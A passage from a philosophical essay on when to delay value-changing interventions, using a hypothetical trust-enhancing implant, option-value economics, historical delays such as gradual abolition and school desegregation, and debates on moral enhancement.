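The check is even harder to apply to Ruth. Meier and D'Sa's patient has to decide about her cancer, and the stimulator affects that choice, whereas Ruth has to decide about the implant itself. Her answer in each state would therefore help determine whether that state continues. Suppose she wants to keep the implant when it is on and have it removed when it is off. Following her usual state would favour the implant after a long enough trial. Following her latest answer would let the clinic decide the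 outcome by choosing when to ask. Following her earliest answer would prevent her from ever changing her mind. The two options that take more work look better. She could read what she wrote in the other state, or the clinic could look for a weaker setting that she accepts in both states.

### Judging how the change came about

In her essay series *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann examines how AI systems might influence what people care about. She argues in *Premise one* (2023) that human values are malleable, and later in the series that a change in them can be legitimate or illegitimate depending on how it happened. This approach avoids the question of which values are better.

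In Ammann's main example, two people come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks and goes to concerts until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Both acquire the same harmless taste, but most people would object to what happened to Elsa. Ammann's explanation is that Daniel directed the process and could have slowed it, stopped it or changed course at any point. A third person, Finley, picks up the taste from videos that a recommendation system keeps serving. Ammann finds this case ambiguous, and she presents her account as provisional.

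Her test gives a mixed result for Ruth's original implant. Ruth asks for it freely, as Daniel might have, but her consent covers only the start. If the implant stops her from reconsidering after she has been swindled, she can't correct course, and from then on she is more like Elsa.

Ammann also thinks it can be wrong to prevent a legitimate change. A society that stopped people from pursuing interests that might transform them would be authoritarian, even if it left their existing values alone. She borrows John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to find out when they are wrong again. A government that banned Daniel from concerts would harm him by keeping his values as they were, just as the cult harms Elsa by changing hers. Anyone who proposes a delay therefore has to consider the risk of blocking a legitimate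 change as well as the risk of allowing an illegitimate one.

Ammann's standard isn't neutral, because self-determination is itself a value, and a monk who has vowed obedience might rank it low. The standard would also normally forbid pressing a button that made everyone on Earth peaceful overnight, a drawback she accepts. Still, the wary Ruth and the trusting Ruth could probably agree that nobody should drug Ruth into either outlook, although they would never agree about the neighbour and the car.

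### Must there be a manipulator?

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) set a more specific condition. They are concerned that AI systems that help professionals make decisions could shift those professionals' values unnoticed. They argue that a person must at least be able, in principle, to become aware of a shift in her values. Otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her deepest commitments, and the shift is inauthentic. They consider this worse than losing a skill, which a doctor, for example, can sometimes recover by working without the software. A doctor whose values have shifted may not notice, and part of her may resist changing back.

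Aboodi criticised this in a commentary the same year. According to Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026), in *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, he argued that such shifts may be a problem when they result from manipulation but are not a separate problem, and that the worry about authenticity is peculiar to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic cultures. Buijsman and his colleagues reply that becoming alienated from one's own identity is a problem that designers of AI systems have to address.

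The first objection has some force, because people often pick up values from friends and colleagues without noticing, and few of them need protection from this. But if manipulation requires a manipulator, the objection leaves a large gap. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose an intention or attitude that can't be found in many cases where algorithms select what people see online. If so, a system could change its users' values as thoroughly as a cult does without anyone having manipulated them. Counting carelessness as manipulation, as some philosophers do, would narrow the gap but also bring Aboodi's position closer to the one he is criticising.

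His second objection is a fair warning against assuming that everyone wants authenticity, but it doesn't refute the complaint. Buijsman and colleagues worried particularly about people outside the United States absorbing American values from language models. A village elder who doesn't care about authenticity could also object to that, because he thinks young people should learn their values from their families.

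The awareness condition also has a weakness. Almost any shift in a person's values is detectable in principle, since she could write down her views now and compare them with her views in five years. In practice, noticing the shift depends on someone having kept a record. Her contentment doesn't show that her values have stayed the same. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on AI systems that behave like people, points out that a user who has gradually handed over her judgement may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement.

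### What a delay can protect

None of these accounts provides a neutral verdict, so a delay meant to last until there is one will never end. A delay can still help people judge the change more carefully. Ruth could use three months to talk to people who have the implant and to some who had it removed. She could write down what she hopes for and what would count as a bad outcome, so that she can consult her original reasons after the change. She could try the implant at a low setting, switch it off, and see whether she still wants it. The clinic could use the time to find out whether people with the implant still change their minds after someone has cheated them, which would help Ruth judge the change both before and after she makes it.

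Delay also favours Ruth's present values, because she acts on them while she waits and would go on doing so if the wait never ended. That may be right for an implant that would disable her judgement. But if the implant would leave her judgement intact, a clinic that kept finding reasons to postpone it would be treating her much as Ammann's authoritarian society treats Daniel. If the purpose of the wait is to let her judge well, it should end once she has had a reasonable chance to do so, even if her sister is still appalled.

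## The option-value argument for waiting

If the implant would improve Ruth's life, she goes without that improvement for as long as she waits. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what she might learn in the meantime. Economists weigh the lost benefit against the value of learning more using a method that came from a debate about wilderness.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that nobody could return to its wild state after development, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. The usual way to assess such a project was to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and approve the project if the total was positive. This method leaves out what a government might learn by waiting. A government that waits can still build next year if the news is good or leave the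 land alone if it is bad, but one that has already built can't undo the development. Keeping the land wild for now is therefore worth more than the usual method implies.

The OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis explains that this argument gives an extra reason to wait only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

### Ruth's implant in numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that the implant will make each year of Ruth's life either 10 points better or 10 points worse, judged by the values she has now. She thinks there is a 60% chance that it will make her life better. If she waits a year, she will find out which. To keep the arithmetic short, only the next two years count.

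| Ruth's choice | Total if the implant is good | Total if it is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, for good | 20 | −20 | 4 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, then decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then adopt | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adopting now is worth 4 on average, so it would be approved under the usual method. Waiting for the answer is worth 6, because Ruth gives up the first year but never has to live with a bad implant.

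The quasi-option value is the part of that 6 that comes from learning. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model from his work with Arrow. For Ruth, the formula is:

quasi-option value = E[max(A, N)] − max(E[A], E[N])

Here A is the value of the second year with the implant, N is its value without the implant, and E is the probability-weighted average. In the first term, Ruth learns the truth and then picks the better option, which gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. In the second, she has to choose on averages alone, so she picks the implant, which averages 2, over going without it, which averages 0. The difference is 4, and it can never be negative, because someone who learns the truth can always ignore it and choose as she would have anyway. It also doesn't depend on Ruth disliking risk.

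She should weigh that 4 against the first year's expected benefit of 2, which she forgoes by waiting. Traeger (2013) puts the rule slightly differently in *What's the Option?*, where she should wait if the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to adopt later without any news exceeds the value of adopting now. In Ruth's case, 4 + 2 is more than 4, so she should wait.

Traeger also distinguishes quasi-option value from another measure called option value, which Dixit and Pindyck took from finance. This is the net gain from being able to postpone, which for Ruth is 6 − 4 = 2, half the quasi-option value. Fisher had argued that the two measures were equivalent, but they differ here, so anyone who quotes an option value should say which one they mean.

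Even a large quasi-option value doesn't always justify waiting. If Ruth were 70% confident that the implant is good, adopting now would be worth 8 and waiting 7. The quasi-option value would still be 3, but she would lose 4 from the delay itself. In this example, she should adopt at once if her confidence exceeds two-thirds. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) corrected another economist who had confused the value of learning with the overall case for waiting. They pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had never claimed that irreversible actions are always wrong.

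Ruth's decision also depends on how impatient she is. If a benefit next year is worth less than half as much to her as the same benefit now, she should go ahead.

The calculation also changes if she might learn nothing by waiting. Suppose she learns the truth with probability q and otherwise adopts without knowing it in the second year. Waiting is then worth 2 + 4q, which beats adopting now only if q is above 0.5.

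Two years is short for a permanent change, though. If the implant lasts ten years, adopting it now is worth 20, and waiting one year for the answer is worth 54. She still gives up only 2 by waiting, but the answer can spare her nine bad years instead of one. Waiting is worthwhile even if it gives her only a 6% chance of learning the truth.

The same reasoning may justify waiting again next year, and again the year after that. For Ruth, it eventually stops doing so. If each year has a one-in-ten chance of producing an answer, she should wait through the first four years, could go either way in the fifth, and should adopt without an answer in the sixth. For a society with no final year, the calculation gives the same result every year unless people lower their estimate of what the next year will teach them, so advocates of a long delay need to say what result, or lack of one, would lower it.

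### If she can switch it off

Suppose Ruth gets the second implant, which has an off switch, and a year of using it tells her whether it is good. If it is bad, she switches it off and loses only that first year. Her total is 20 if the implant is good and −10 if it is bad, so the trial is worth 8 on average. The trial is better than waiting, even if waiting is certain to give her the answer, because she gets the benefit of the first year while she learns.

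The trial is worth less if the implant can remove her wish to reverse it. Let r be the probability that someone with a bad implant declines to switch it off. The trial is then worth 8 − 4r, and waiting is better if r is above 0.5. If r is 1, the trial is worth 4, the same as an implant with no switch.

But waiting may teach her nothing. Given both risks, waiting beats the trial only if q and r add up to more than 1.5. So if the wait has at most an even chance of producing an answer, waiting can't beat the trial, even if nobody ever uses the switch.

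Over ten years, r matters much more. A year's wait that is certain to bring the answer is still worth 54, while the trial is worth 56 − 36r, so waiting is better once r exceeds about 6%. The off switch saves Ruth only one year of waiting, but if she no longer wants to use it, she may spend nine more years with a bad implant. For a long-lasting change in values, a small chance of losing the wish to reverse it can outweigh the convenience of trying it first.

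Estimating r is hard because it should count only people who would have kept the implant however badly it turned out, not those who have found that trusting people suits them. Telling the two groups apart requires the test described earlier, which checks whether people with the implant still reconsider after someone has cheated them.

### Other things that nobody can undo

The argument assumes that a person can reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to adopt. One objection, which Pugh set aside, is that the past is permanent. Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible. If Ruth waits and the implant turns out to be good, she never gets back the first year she could have had with it.

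That is true, but the calculation already includes it. Irreversibility favours waiting because it limits the choices she will have later. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) describes a way to make this precise, in which one position is more flexible than another if, for any given cost, a person can reach more positions from it. On this definition, how reversible a change is depends on the cost of undoing it. Suppose Ruth would lose k points by having a bad implant removed, whether through surgery, expense or lasting headaches. The trial is then worth 8 − 0.4k, and waiting is better only if k is more than 5, which is half the harm of one bad year. A change can therefore be worth trying even if it is costly to undo.

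Sunstein contrasts the economists' idea of irreversibility with one from environmental ethics, in which some harms are irreversible because they are different in kind from ordinary losses. On that view, someone might object to Ruth's implant that nobody should permanently alter a person's character, whatever the benefits. This isn't an option-value argument. No trial result would change the objector's mind, so they should propose a ban rather than a delay.

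The option-value argument suits legislators better than prospective parents. Parents who decline to edit an embryo because they want more information are making a final decision for that child, just as they would be if they edited it, unless they freeze the embryo until the information arrives. For a country, waiting is still easier to reverse than editing, because a country that forbids editing this year can allow it for other embryos next year.

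### Where the information comes from

In Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives over time regardless of what anyone does. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, in which people can learn the effects of an action only by taking it. Drilling exploratory wells to learn whether there is oil off the coast of California is dependent learning. Studying the medicinal properties of wild plants is independent, since biologists can do it without anyone clearing the land. If information comes only from acting, the case for acting to some extent now is stronger.

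Implants seem more like the oil case, because nobody can describe life with an implant until someone has one. Ruth can wait for that evidence only because someone else gets an implant first.

Suppose a whole country faces her choice, with the original permanent implant. If everyone adopts now, each person can expect 4. If everyone waits a year and nobody learns anything, each can expect only 2. But if 1% of people volunteer while everyone else watches, and 1% is enough to reveal the truth, the volunteers can expect 4 each and the others 6, for an average of 5.98. Everyone would therefore prefer somebody else to go first.

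The calculation supports a small trial over both a universal rollout and a universal wait. How small it can be is an empirical question. Fisher and Hanemann make the same point about land, where the answer depends on how much people must develop before they learn something, and how quickly they stop learning more from further development. A thousand volunteers might be enough to show whether the implant causes headaches within a month. Showing whether it changes how a town treats strangers might require giving it to most of the town, and by then the change would no longer be confined to a trial.

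Research also costs money, and Fisher and Hanemann note that nobody should pay more for information than it is worth. In Ruth's two-year example, waiting is worth 2 more than adopting now, so she should pay up to 2 for the information.

### When the choice is how much

Ruth's choice about the implant is all-or-nothing, but many changes that affect values are a matter of degree, such as how heavily people rely on AI assistants. For those changes, the prospect of learning more doesn't always favour restraint.

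In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein published a general condition for when the prospect of better information should make people use less of something now. It should if, on average, using an extra unit looks more harmful to the future as their beliefs become more definite. An all-or-nothing choice like Ruth's meets this condition if adopting affects her future only by removing the choice and adding a gain or loss that doesn't depend on what she learns. This is because a choice is worth more to someone who will know more when she makes it.

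Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) show in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* how the result can fail. They ask whether people should cut back on an enjoyable but possibly toxic substance when scientists are about to learn more about it. The harm depends on how much of the substance has built up over time.

People can adjust to what scientists find, so they can expect to be better off later, which is a reason to worry less and use more now. But their future will also depend on what the findings are, and this extra uncertainty is a reason to be careful. Gollier and colleagues find that the second effect is larger only if people's prudence, meaning how strongly they save in response to a riskier future, is more than twice their aversion to risk. For one standard family of preferences, this requires relative risk aversion to be below 1, and estimates of it range from 0.1 to 100.

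In their simulations, when people were only mildly averse to risk, replacing useless research with fairly informative research cut the best level of early use from 10 units to 4. It fell below 2 if people could not remove what had already built up. With greater aversion to risk, however, better research could increase early use.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that Arrow and Fisher's effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, though it fails when people are very reluctant to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another.

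Heavy use of AI assistants is more like the toxic substance than Ruth's operation, because exposure accumulates and people can increase or reduce it. Someone who wants society to cut back until the research is complete may be right, but they need to argue both that the effects could be permanent and that people should fear the bad outcome enough for the precautionary effect to dominate.

### Whether she can still judge at the end

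The two-period model assumes that Ruth gains information while she waits but keeps the same values. But people's values can change while they wait, and AI assistants may change them too gradually for anyone to notice.

Suppose Ruth spends her year talking to the clinic's chatbot, which slowly warms her to implants, or her sister moves in and spends the year warning her about them. Either might leave her unable to judge the evidence properly. Let m be the probability that she gets the answer backwards at the end of the year, adopting a bad implant or refusing a good one, without realising that her judgement has suffered. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10m, which is less than adopting now if m is above 0.2.

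One chance in five isn't much, considering how hard it is to notice such influence. Still, this is no reason to adopt blindly unless the distortion affects only people who wait. If Ruth's judgement is already poor, her initial 60% estimate is unreliable too. Some changes during the wait are also improvements. Her judgement hasn't been distorted if she becomes more patient with people during the year and then decides that she doesn't need the implant.

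A written record of her original standards and a review of the evidence by someone outside the clinic are useful here too. Neither precaution would help if the same influence were acting on everyone at once, because the outside reviewer would have changed along with her.

### What the wait itself rules out

Waiting can also be irreversible. The clinic might close, or Ruth might become too ill for surgery. If the probability that she loses the chance is s, waiting is worth 6(1 − s), so she should adopt now if s is more than a third.

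Gollier and colleagues describe a similar problem that the economist Charles Kolstad raised about pollution. If a country invests in equipment to control pollution and then learns that the damage is small, it can't immediately get its money back. The spending is therefore irreversible, as the emissions it was meant to prevent may also be. In Kolstad's model, the irreversibility of the spending makes precautionary policies a mistake.

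A moratorium on implants would itself cause irreversible losses. If it lasted ten years, the surgeons who know how to fit them might retire, and the companies that make them might fail. Lifting the ban would then restore Ruth's legal right to an implant, but she might have no way to get one. Governments can reduce this risk by stopping routine use but letting research continue, which also gives them evidence to learn from.

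This doesn't mean the two kinds of irreversibility cancel out. A society can usually rebuild an industry, at some cost and with some delay. Restoring a population's ability to change its mind would be much harder. In Graham-Tomasi's terms, it matters how many positions remain available after each choice and how hard they are to reach.

### Learning what people will want

So far Ruth has been waiting for facts about the implant, but she may also learn about herself. After a year she might care either more or less about trusting people than she does now.

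Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, study a similar question about natural resources. A planner controls a fixed stock of a resource, such as oil, that people can use only once. At some unknown date, people will come to value it either more or less than they do now. The planner wants to respect their preferences and must decide whether to save more in case they come to value it more.

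She should save extra oil only if she expects people's preferences for it to strengthen on average. If a possible rise and a possible fall balance each other, her best plan is the same as if preferences were never going to change. For example, an even chance that people will value oil 50% more or 50% less gives her no reason to save extra, but an even chance that they will value it twice as much or half as much does, because on average they would value it 25% more.

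*Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) described uncertainty about future preferences as a potentially powerful reason for conservation, equivalent under certain conditions to giving future benefits more weight. Beltratti and colleagues later narrowed the cases in which that reason applies.

This seems to conflict with Ruth's example. If she thought the implant was equally likely to be good or bad, adopting it now would be worth nothing on average, but waiting to find out would be worth 5. The cases differ because Ruth might refuse the implant after finding out, while learning what people want doesn't change how the planner uses her remaining oil. If oil becomes twice as valuable in every later year, the best way to spread it over those years stays the same. Uncertainty about future preferences therefore adds option value to waiting only when learning them could change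 a decision.

Beltratti and colleagues also consider things, such as forests, that people value for their own sake as well as for use. Uncertainty about future preferences can then lead the planner to preserve more or less than she would if preferences were fixed. She should preserve less if there is only a small chance that people will come to value forests more.

Two things change when people are waiting to learn preferences instead of facts. The first is how much the new information is worth to the person waiting. If Ruth learns that the implant causes seizures, she has corrected a mistake she would always have wanted to correct. But if a year of burglaries makes her more suspicious, she has a new standard, which her earlier self might not accept as a better one. Beltratti and colleagues assume that their planner wants to defer to later preferences. Whether Ruth should defer to hers depends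 on how she came to have them, so Ammann's distinction between Daniel and Elsa is relevant here.

Second, the decision may determine the preferences. In the oil model, preferences change by chance, whatever the planner does. Beltratti and colleagues mention that future generations may care less about nature because their world will be more artificial, and may be content with that. But how artificial the world becomes depends partly on how much nature today's planners destroy. A planner who clears all the forests may leave behind people who don't miss them, and she could then cite their contentment as evidence that she chose well.

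Ruth's implant raises this problem more directly because its purpose is to change her preferences. The quasi-option value formula requires a single scale for comparing life with and without the implant. Suppose the implant would make Ruth rate every year with it at +10, including the bad ones. By her later values, adopting now is worth 20, and waiting couldn't improve on that. By her present values, adopting now is still worth 4, and she should wait. Research can't settle which figure to use, just as it couldn't settle Pettigrew's weights.

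She can avoid part of this problem by counting only outcomes she would consider bad under either set of values, which probably include losing her savings. If she waits to learn how often people with the implant lose their savings, that information will be useful whether she ends up trusting or wary.

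## The cost of postponing moral progress

Ruth bears the consequences of her own delay and can end it whenever she likes. In two of the best-known delays in the history of moral reform, the people who decided to wait lost little by waiting, while other people remained in slavery or in segregated schools.

### Gradual abolition

In 1792 the British Parliament received more than 500 petitions against the slave trade. On 2 April William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in the House of Commons, moved to abolish the trade at once. He had lost a similar motion a year earlier by 163 votes to 88. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, proposed inserting the word "gradually" as a compromise. MPs accepted his amendment by 193 votes to 125 and passed the amended resolution by 230 to 85.

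Three weeks later Dundas suggested ending the slave trade on 1 January 1800. The Commons brought the date forward to 1796, and Dundas withdrew from the proceedings. The House of Lords then voted to hold its own inquiry, heard witnesses on six days and let the session end without a decision. In 1796 another abolition bill failed in the Commons by 74 votes to 70. Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807, with only 16 MPs voting against.

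Mullen (2021) estimates in *Henry Dundas* that British ships carried more than 583,000 Africans from 1793 onwards, about 39,000 a year. His figure comes from SlaveVoyages, a database that reconstructs slaving voyages. Even Dundas's own timetable would have made a large difference. SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* estimates that British ships carried 283,959 people after 1800, nearly all of them before the ban took effect.

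These figures measure the trade during the delay. They may overstate how many people prompt abolition would have saved, because ships from other countries might have carried some of them instead, as Dundas warned at the time.

Historians also disagree about whether Dundas's amendment caused the delay. The argument became public when Edinburgh's council approved a plaque for his monument that attributes the enslavement of more than half a million Africans to his actions. Mullen thinks the evidence supports the view that Dundas delayed abolition. Within days of the 1792 vote, Dundas was negotiating with West Indian planters. In 1794 he told Wilberforce that he had used all his influence to keep the question from coming up, at least during the war with France. He also spoke against the bill that failed by four votes in 1796.

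McCarthy (2022), in *Bad History*, replies that no single politician could have delayed abolition for fifteen years. The king and most of the Lords opposed it. War with France and the uprising of enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, made many MPs afraid of any reform. She also doubts that Dundas delivered the Scottish vote in 1796, since 12 Scottish MPs voted against the bill, one voted for it and 31 didn't vote.

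Immediate abolition would probably have failed in 1792 whatever Dundas did. Wilberforce thought it had no chance in the Lords. Stephen Fuller, who lobbied in London for Jamaica's planters, believed his side would have won even in the Commons if Dundas hadn't added the "fatal word". The case against Dundas is stronger for 1796, when the bill lost by only four votes and one powerful minister could have changed the result. But the Lords had shelved even a partial ban two years earlier, so they might well have stopped that bill too.

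So the amendment probably doesn't explain the fifteen-year delay by itself. But it let MPs vote for abolition while the trade went on, and opponents soon saw that this helped them. Three days after the vote, Fuller wrote that the abolitionists' victory mattered less than it had seemed, because they didn't know what to do with it.

The planters also had a reason to buy more people before abolition. Dundas argued in 1795 that they needed to import enough people to maintain their workforce afterwards. British ships carried about 30,000 people a year between 1776 and 1800 and about 40,000 a year from then until the ban, according to SlaveVoyages estimates. The American war had held down the earlier figure, so stockpiling can't explain the whole rise. Still, announcing the end of a profitable practice far in advance will probably increase it in the meantime.

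### Heyrick's case against gradualism

The Act of 1807 banned the British slave trade but left slavery itself in place in the colonies, and most leading abolitionists expected it to die out slowly. In 1824 Elizabeth Heyrick, a campaigner from Leicester, attacked this view in *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*. She argued that people who contemplate gradual emancipation gradually become indifferent to it. In her view, strong feeling produces strong effort but doesn't last, so the surest way to defeat a reform is to delay it. She thought the idea of gradual emancipation must have come from slaveholders.

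This is a problem for the two-period model, which assumes that someone who waits will still be willing to act once the answer is known. An earlier section described how a change can remove people's wish to reverse it, and Heyrick claims that a delay can also remove their wish to make it. The 1796 vote offers some support for her claim. McCarthy cites the historian Dale Porter, who found that some of Wilberforce's supporters had relaxed after earlier successes and didn't turn up. But fear of revolution had also reduced public enthusiasm, so the passage of time was not the only cause.

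Heyrick also objected to timing emancipation to suit the planters' finances. She argued that planters had only an interest in denying enslaved people the freedom they had a right to, and that anyone who waited for planters to cooperate would wait forever. She rejected the claim that enslaved people needed preparation before they could use their freedom well, because if slavery had degraded them, more of it wouldn't help. She compared the argument to keeping a sick man in a plague hospital until he developed a capacity to enjoy fresh air.

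She relied on a survey by the abolitionist Thomas Clarkson, who reported not one case of bad behaviour among more than 500,000 emancipated people, many of them in Saint-Domingue. That is not credible for any group of that size. But her point about preparation doesn't depend on the survey, because it applies whenever a delay would prolong the condition that supposedly makes people unready.

Britain ended slavery in most of its colonies in 1834. It compensated the owners and required most of the people they had enslaved to work for them as "apprentices" for up to four more years.

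### All deliberate speed

In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional but put off deciding how quickly they had to change. The black plaintiffs' lawyers, from the civil rights organisation NAACP, wanted the order to say "forthwith". According to the Library of Congress's *With All Deliberate Speed*, Chief Justice Earl Warren preferred "with all deliberate speed", a phrase Justice Felix Frankfurter had suggested. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1955), the Court used that phrase when it told the lower courts to see that the plaintiffs entered desegregated schools.

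School districts had to start promptly and could get more time only by showing that they needed it for practical reasons such as buildings, staff or transport. They couldn't refuse merely because they disagreed with the ruling. But the Court set no deadline, and it gave the main responsibility to local school authorities, many of which had been running the segregated schools. DocsTeach's *Judgment Brown v. Board*, from the US National Archives, says the Court's vague wording allowed many states to stall.

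They stalled desegregation very effectively. *Brown at 60* (Orfield, Frankenberg and colleagues, 2014) reports that by 1960 one black student in a thousand in the South attended school with white students. By 1964, 2.3% were in majority-white schools, according to Facing South's *As diversity in schools increases, so does segregation* (2014), and 98% were still in all-black schools, according to *Southern Schools* (Frankenberg, Siegel-Hawley and colleagues). A girl who started school at six in the autumn of 1955 would have been fifteen by then.

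Penalties brought about the school desegregation that the 1955 ruling hadn't. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 allowed the federal government to sue segregated districts and cut off their funding, and in 1968 the Supreme Court demanded immediate and comprehensive desegregation. By 1970 the South had the most integrated schools in the country. The share of its black students in majority-white schools peaked at 43.5% in 1988.

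Martin Luther King made the best-known argument against this kind of waiting in *Letter From a Birmingham Jail* (King, 1963), after white clergymen in Birmingham, Alabama, had called his protests there untimely. He wrote that for black Americans "Wait" had almost always meant "Never". He was especially disappointed in white moderates who agreed with his aims but thought they could set "the timetable for another man's freedom". He also rejected the idea that time cures injustice by itself, arguing that time is neutral and that opponents of reform had used it better than supporters had.

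King accepted some delays. Local civil rights leaders had earlier suspended their demonstrations in return for promises from Birmingham's merchants to take down humiliating racial signs from their shops. A few signs came down and then went back up. King's campaign later postponed its protests until after the mayoral election, and then until after the run-off. Those postponements had a purpose and an end date, and the people who chose them were the ones the delay would harm.

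### Who pays and who decides

In Ruth's calculation, the gains and losses from waiting both fall on her. But in 1792 an MP could spend another year finding out how the sugar estates would cope without losing anything himself, while the people for whom that year mattered most had no vote. Dundas also wanted the cooperation of the colonial assemblies, which slaveholders dominated, so some of those who profited from the delay would have had a say in when it ended.

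A defender of delay can reply that the gradualists misused the option-value argument, which properly applied supported the abolitionists. Shipping a person across the Atlantic was irreversible. A ban was easier to undo, as France showed when it abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802. Waiting would also have taught little, because parliamentary inquiries between 1788 and 1790 had already exposed how the trade worked.

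That seems right, but the misuse was predictable, because people who benefit from the present arrangement tend to see the reform as the irreversible step and to want more evidence about it. A delay is more trustworthy when its end date is fixed, when those who want more time have to justify it, and when the people harmed by the delay help decide how long it lasts. The 1955 ruling required school districts to justify needing more time, but it achieved little for nine years because it set no deadline and no credible penalty.

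The case against delay also looks easier in hindsight than it was, because nearly everyone now admires abolition and desegregation. But in the early twentieth century, many people who considered themselves progressive supported the compulsory sterilisation of those they judged unfit to have children. US states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. A ten-year wait would have spared some of them an operation that nobody could reliably undo. Reformers have sometimes moved too slowly and sometimes too fast, and the people harmed were seldom those who had decided how quickly to act.

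### The reversal test

People who oppose a change may have good reasons, or they may just prefer what they already have. In an experiment published in 1989, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate, then offered each a swap. About nine in ten kept what they had. When a third group chose freely between the two, 56% took the mug, so the students' tastes can't explain why so few traded.

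In *The Reversal Test*, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) propose a way to detect status quo bias in ethical arguments. When someone says that increasing some quantity would be bad, they suggest asking whether reducing it would be good. A person who thinks that would be bad too is claiming that the present amount is about as good as any nearby alternative, and should explain why. If they can't, there is reason to suspect that they are biased towards the status quo.

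Someone who thinks it would be bad if everyone became slightly more trusting probably wouldn't want everyone to become slightly more suspicious either. If so, they have to explain why people happen to have about the right amount of trust, although nobody chose that amount.

Bostrom and Ord add a second version, the double reversal test. In an adaptation about trust, a chemical in the water supply is about to make everyone more suspicious, and mild implants could cancel the effect. Most people would probably accept them. Years later the chemical disappears, so anyone who keeps the implant will become more trusting than people are today. If removing the implants then would be a mistake, that is a strong reason to think they would be a good idea now, without any chemical.

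The sister has several possible answers, and Bostrom and Ord discuss most of them. Evolution may have balanced the danger of being cheated against the danger of having no friends, although in small groups whose members all knew one another. Moving to a new level of trust might cause problems even if the new level is better. The implant might also have unforeseen side effects. That is a reason to delay rather than refuse, because research could reduce the risk. Someone who says "not yet" can therefore pass the test if she can say what she is waiting to find out.

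Other philosophers have defended the preference for the status quo. G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing that exists even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. Jacob Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) that status quo bias can be fully rational. Ruth's friends may love her as she is, including her wariness, without thinking that wariness is ideal. That gives them a reason to regret her losing her wariness, but this reason should hardly outweigh a large benefit to Ruth.

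Changes in values further complicate the double reversal test. By the time the chemical disappears, everyone has had an implant for years. If people then want to keep their implants, that wish may be an effect of the implants, so it is poor evidence about what people should choose today. An observer who imagines the scene from outside avoids this problem, but has to judge it by her present values.

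The test also works best on a quantity that can go up or down a little. Ruth's original implant would both raise her trust and stop her from reconsidering it after someone had swindled her. The sister can easily explain why that is bad without claiming that people now revise their values exactly as readily as they should. She can agree that giving up on honesty after every disappointment would be too ready a revision, and still object that someone who could never revise their values would be unable to correct any mistake in them. The test is therefore a serious challenge to those who oppose a mild, adjustable implant, but only a slight one to those who oppose the original.

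### Is moral enhancement urgent?

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think that people need better moral motives soon. Their paper *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity* (2008) and book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) start from the claim that it is easier to do great harm than great good. One person can kill many people in a few minutes but can rarely save as many, and technology keeps increasing the harm that a small group can do. Human moral psychology evolved in small communities with simple tools. People care most about those close to them and about the near future, and they feel less responsible for what they allow than for what they do. Persson and Savulescu think this leaves humanity badly equipped to deal with weapons of mass destruction or climate change.

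Persson and Savulescu doubt that education alone will work fast enough. They therefore want research into biomedical ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, and in 2008 they argued that such methods should be compulsory if safe and effective ones were ever developed. Yet they also regard enhancing intelligence as dangerous until moral enhancement catches up, so they urge haste only with moral enhancement.

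The urgency of moral enhancement depends on how likely a global catastrophe is without it and how likely hasty enhancement is to cause something equally bad. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year and that moral enhancement would halve it. Waiting thirty years would then add about 1.5 percentage points to the risk. If hasty enhancement had more than a 1.5% chance of causing something equally bad, and thirty years of research would prevent that, it would be better to wait. If the annual risk were ten times higher, waiting would add about 12 points, and the case for haste would be far stronger.

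Halving the risk would also be difficult. If one malicious person can cause the catastrophe, making most people kinder has a limited effect, and the most dangerous people are the least likely to volunteer. This makes compulsion appealing, but a compulsory programme would give a government control over its citizens' motives, and the officials running it would have the same moral defects as everyone else.

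In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), John Harris objects to interventions that would make it impossible for people to act badly, because they would take away freedom. He borrows a phrase from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes human beings able to stand "though free to fall". Harris thinks there is no virtue in doing what one could not avoid doing, so people would lose something valuable even if the world became safer. He prefers to improve people's reasoning and knowledge, which would help them work out what is right and choose it.

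Persson and Savulescu reply that kind people already can't bring themselves to do some terrible things, and nobody thinks them less free for it. A treatment that made others equally kind would leave them acting for reasons, just as kind people do now. This answers Harris if the treatment only strengthens a motive that people can still weigh against other motives, but not if it makes them unable to reconsider, as Ruth's original implant would. Harris's objection also doesn't support delay as such, because a method that destroys freedom would still be unacceptable after thirty years of waiting.

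### What experiments can change so far

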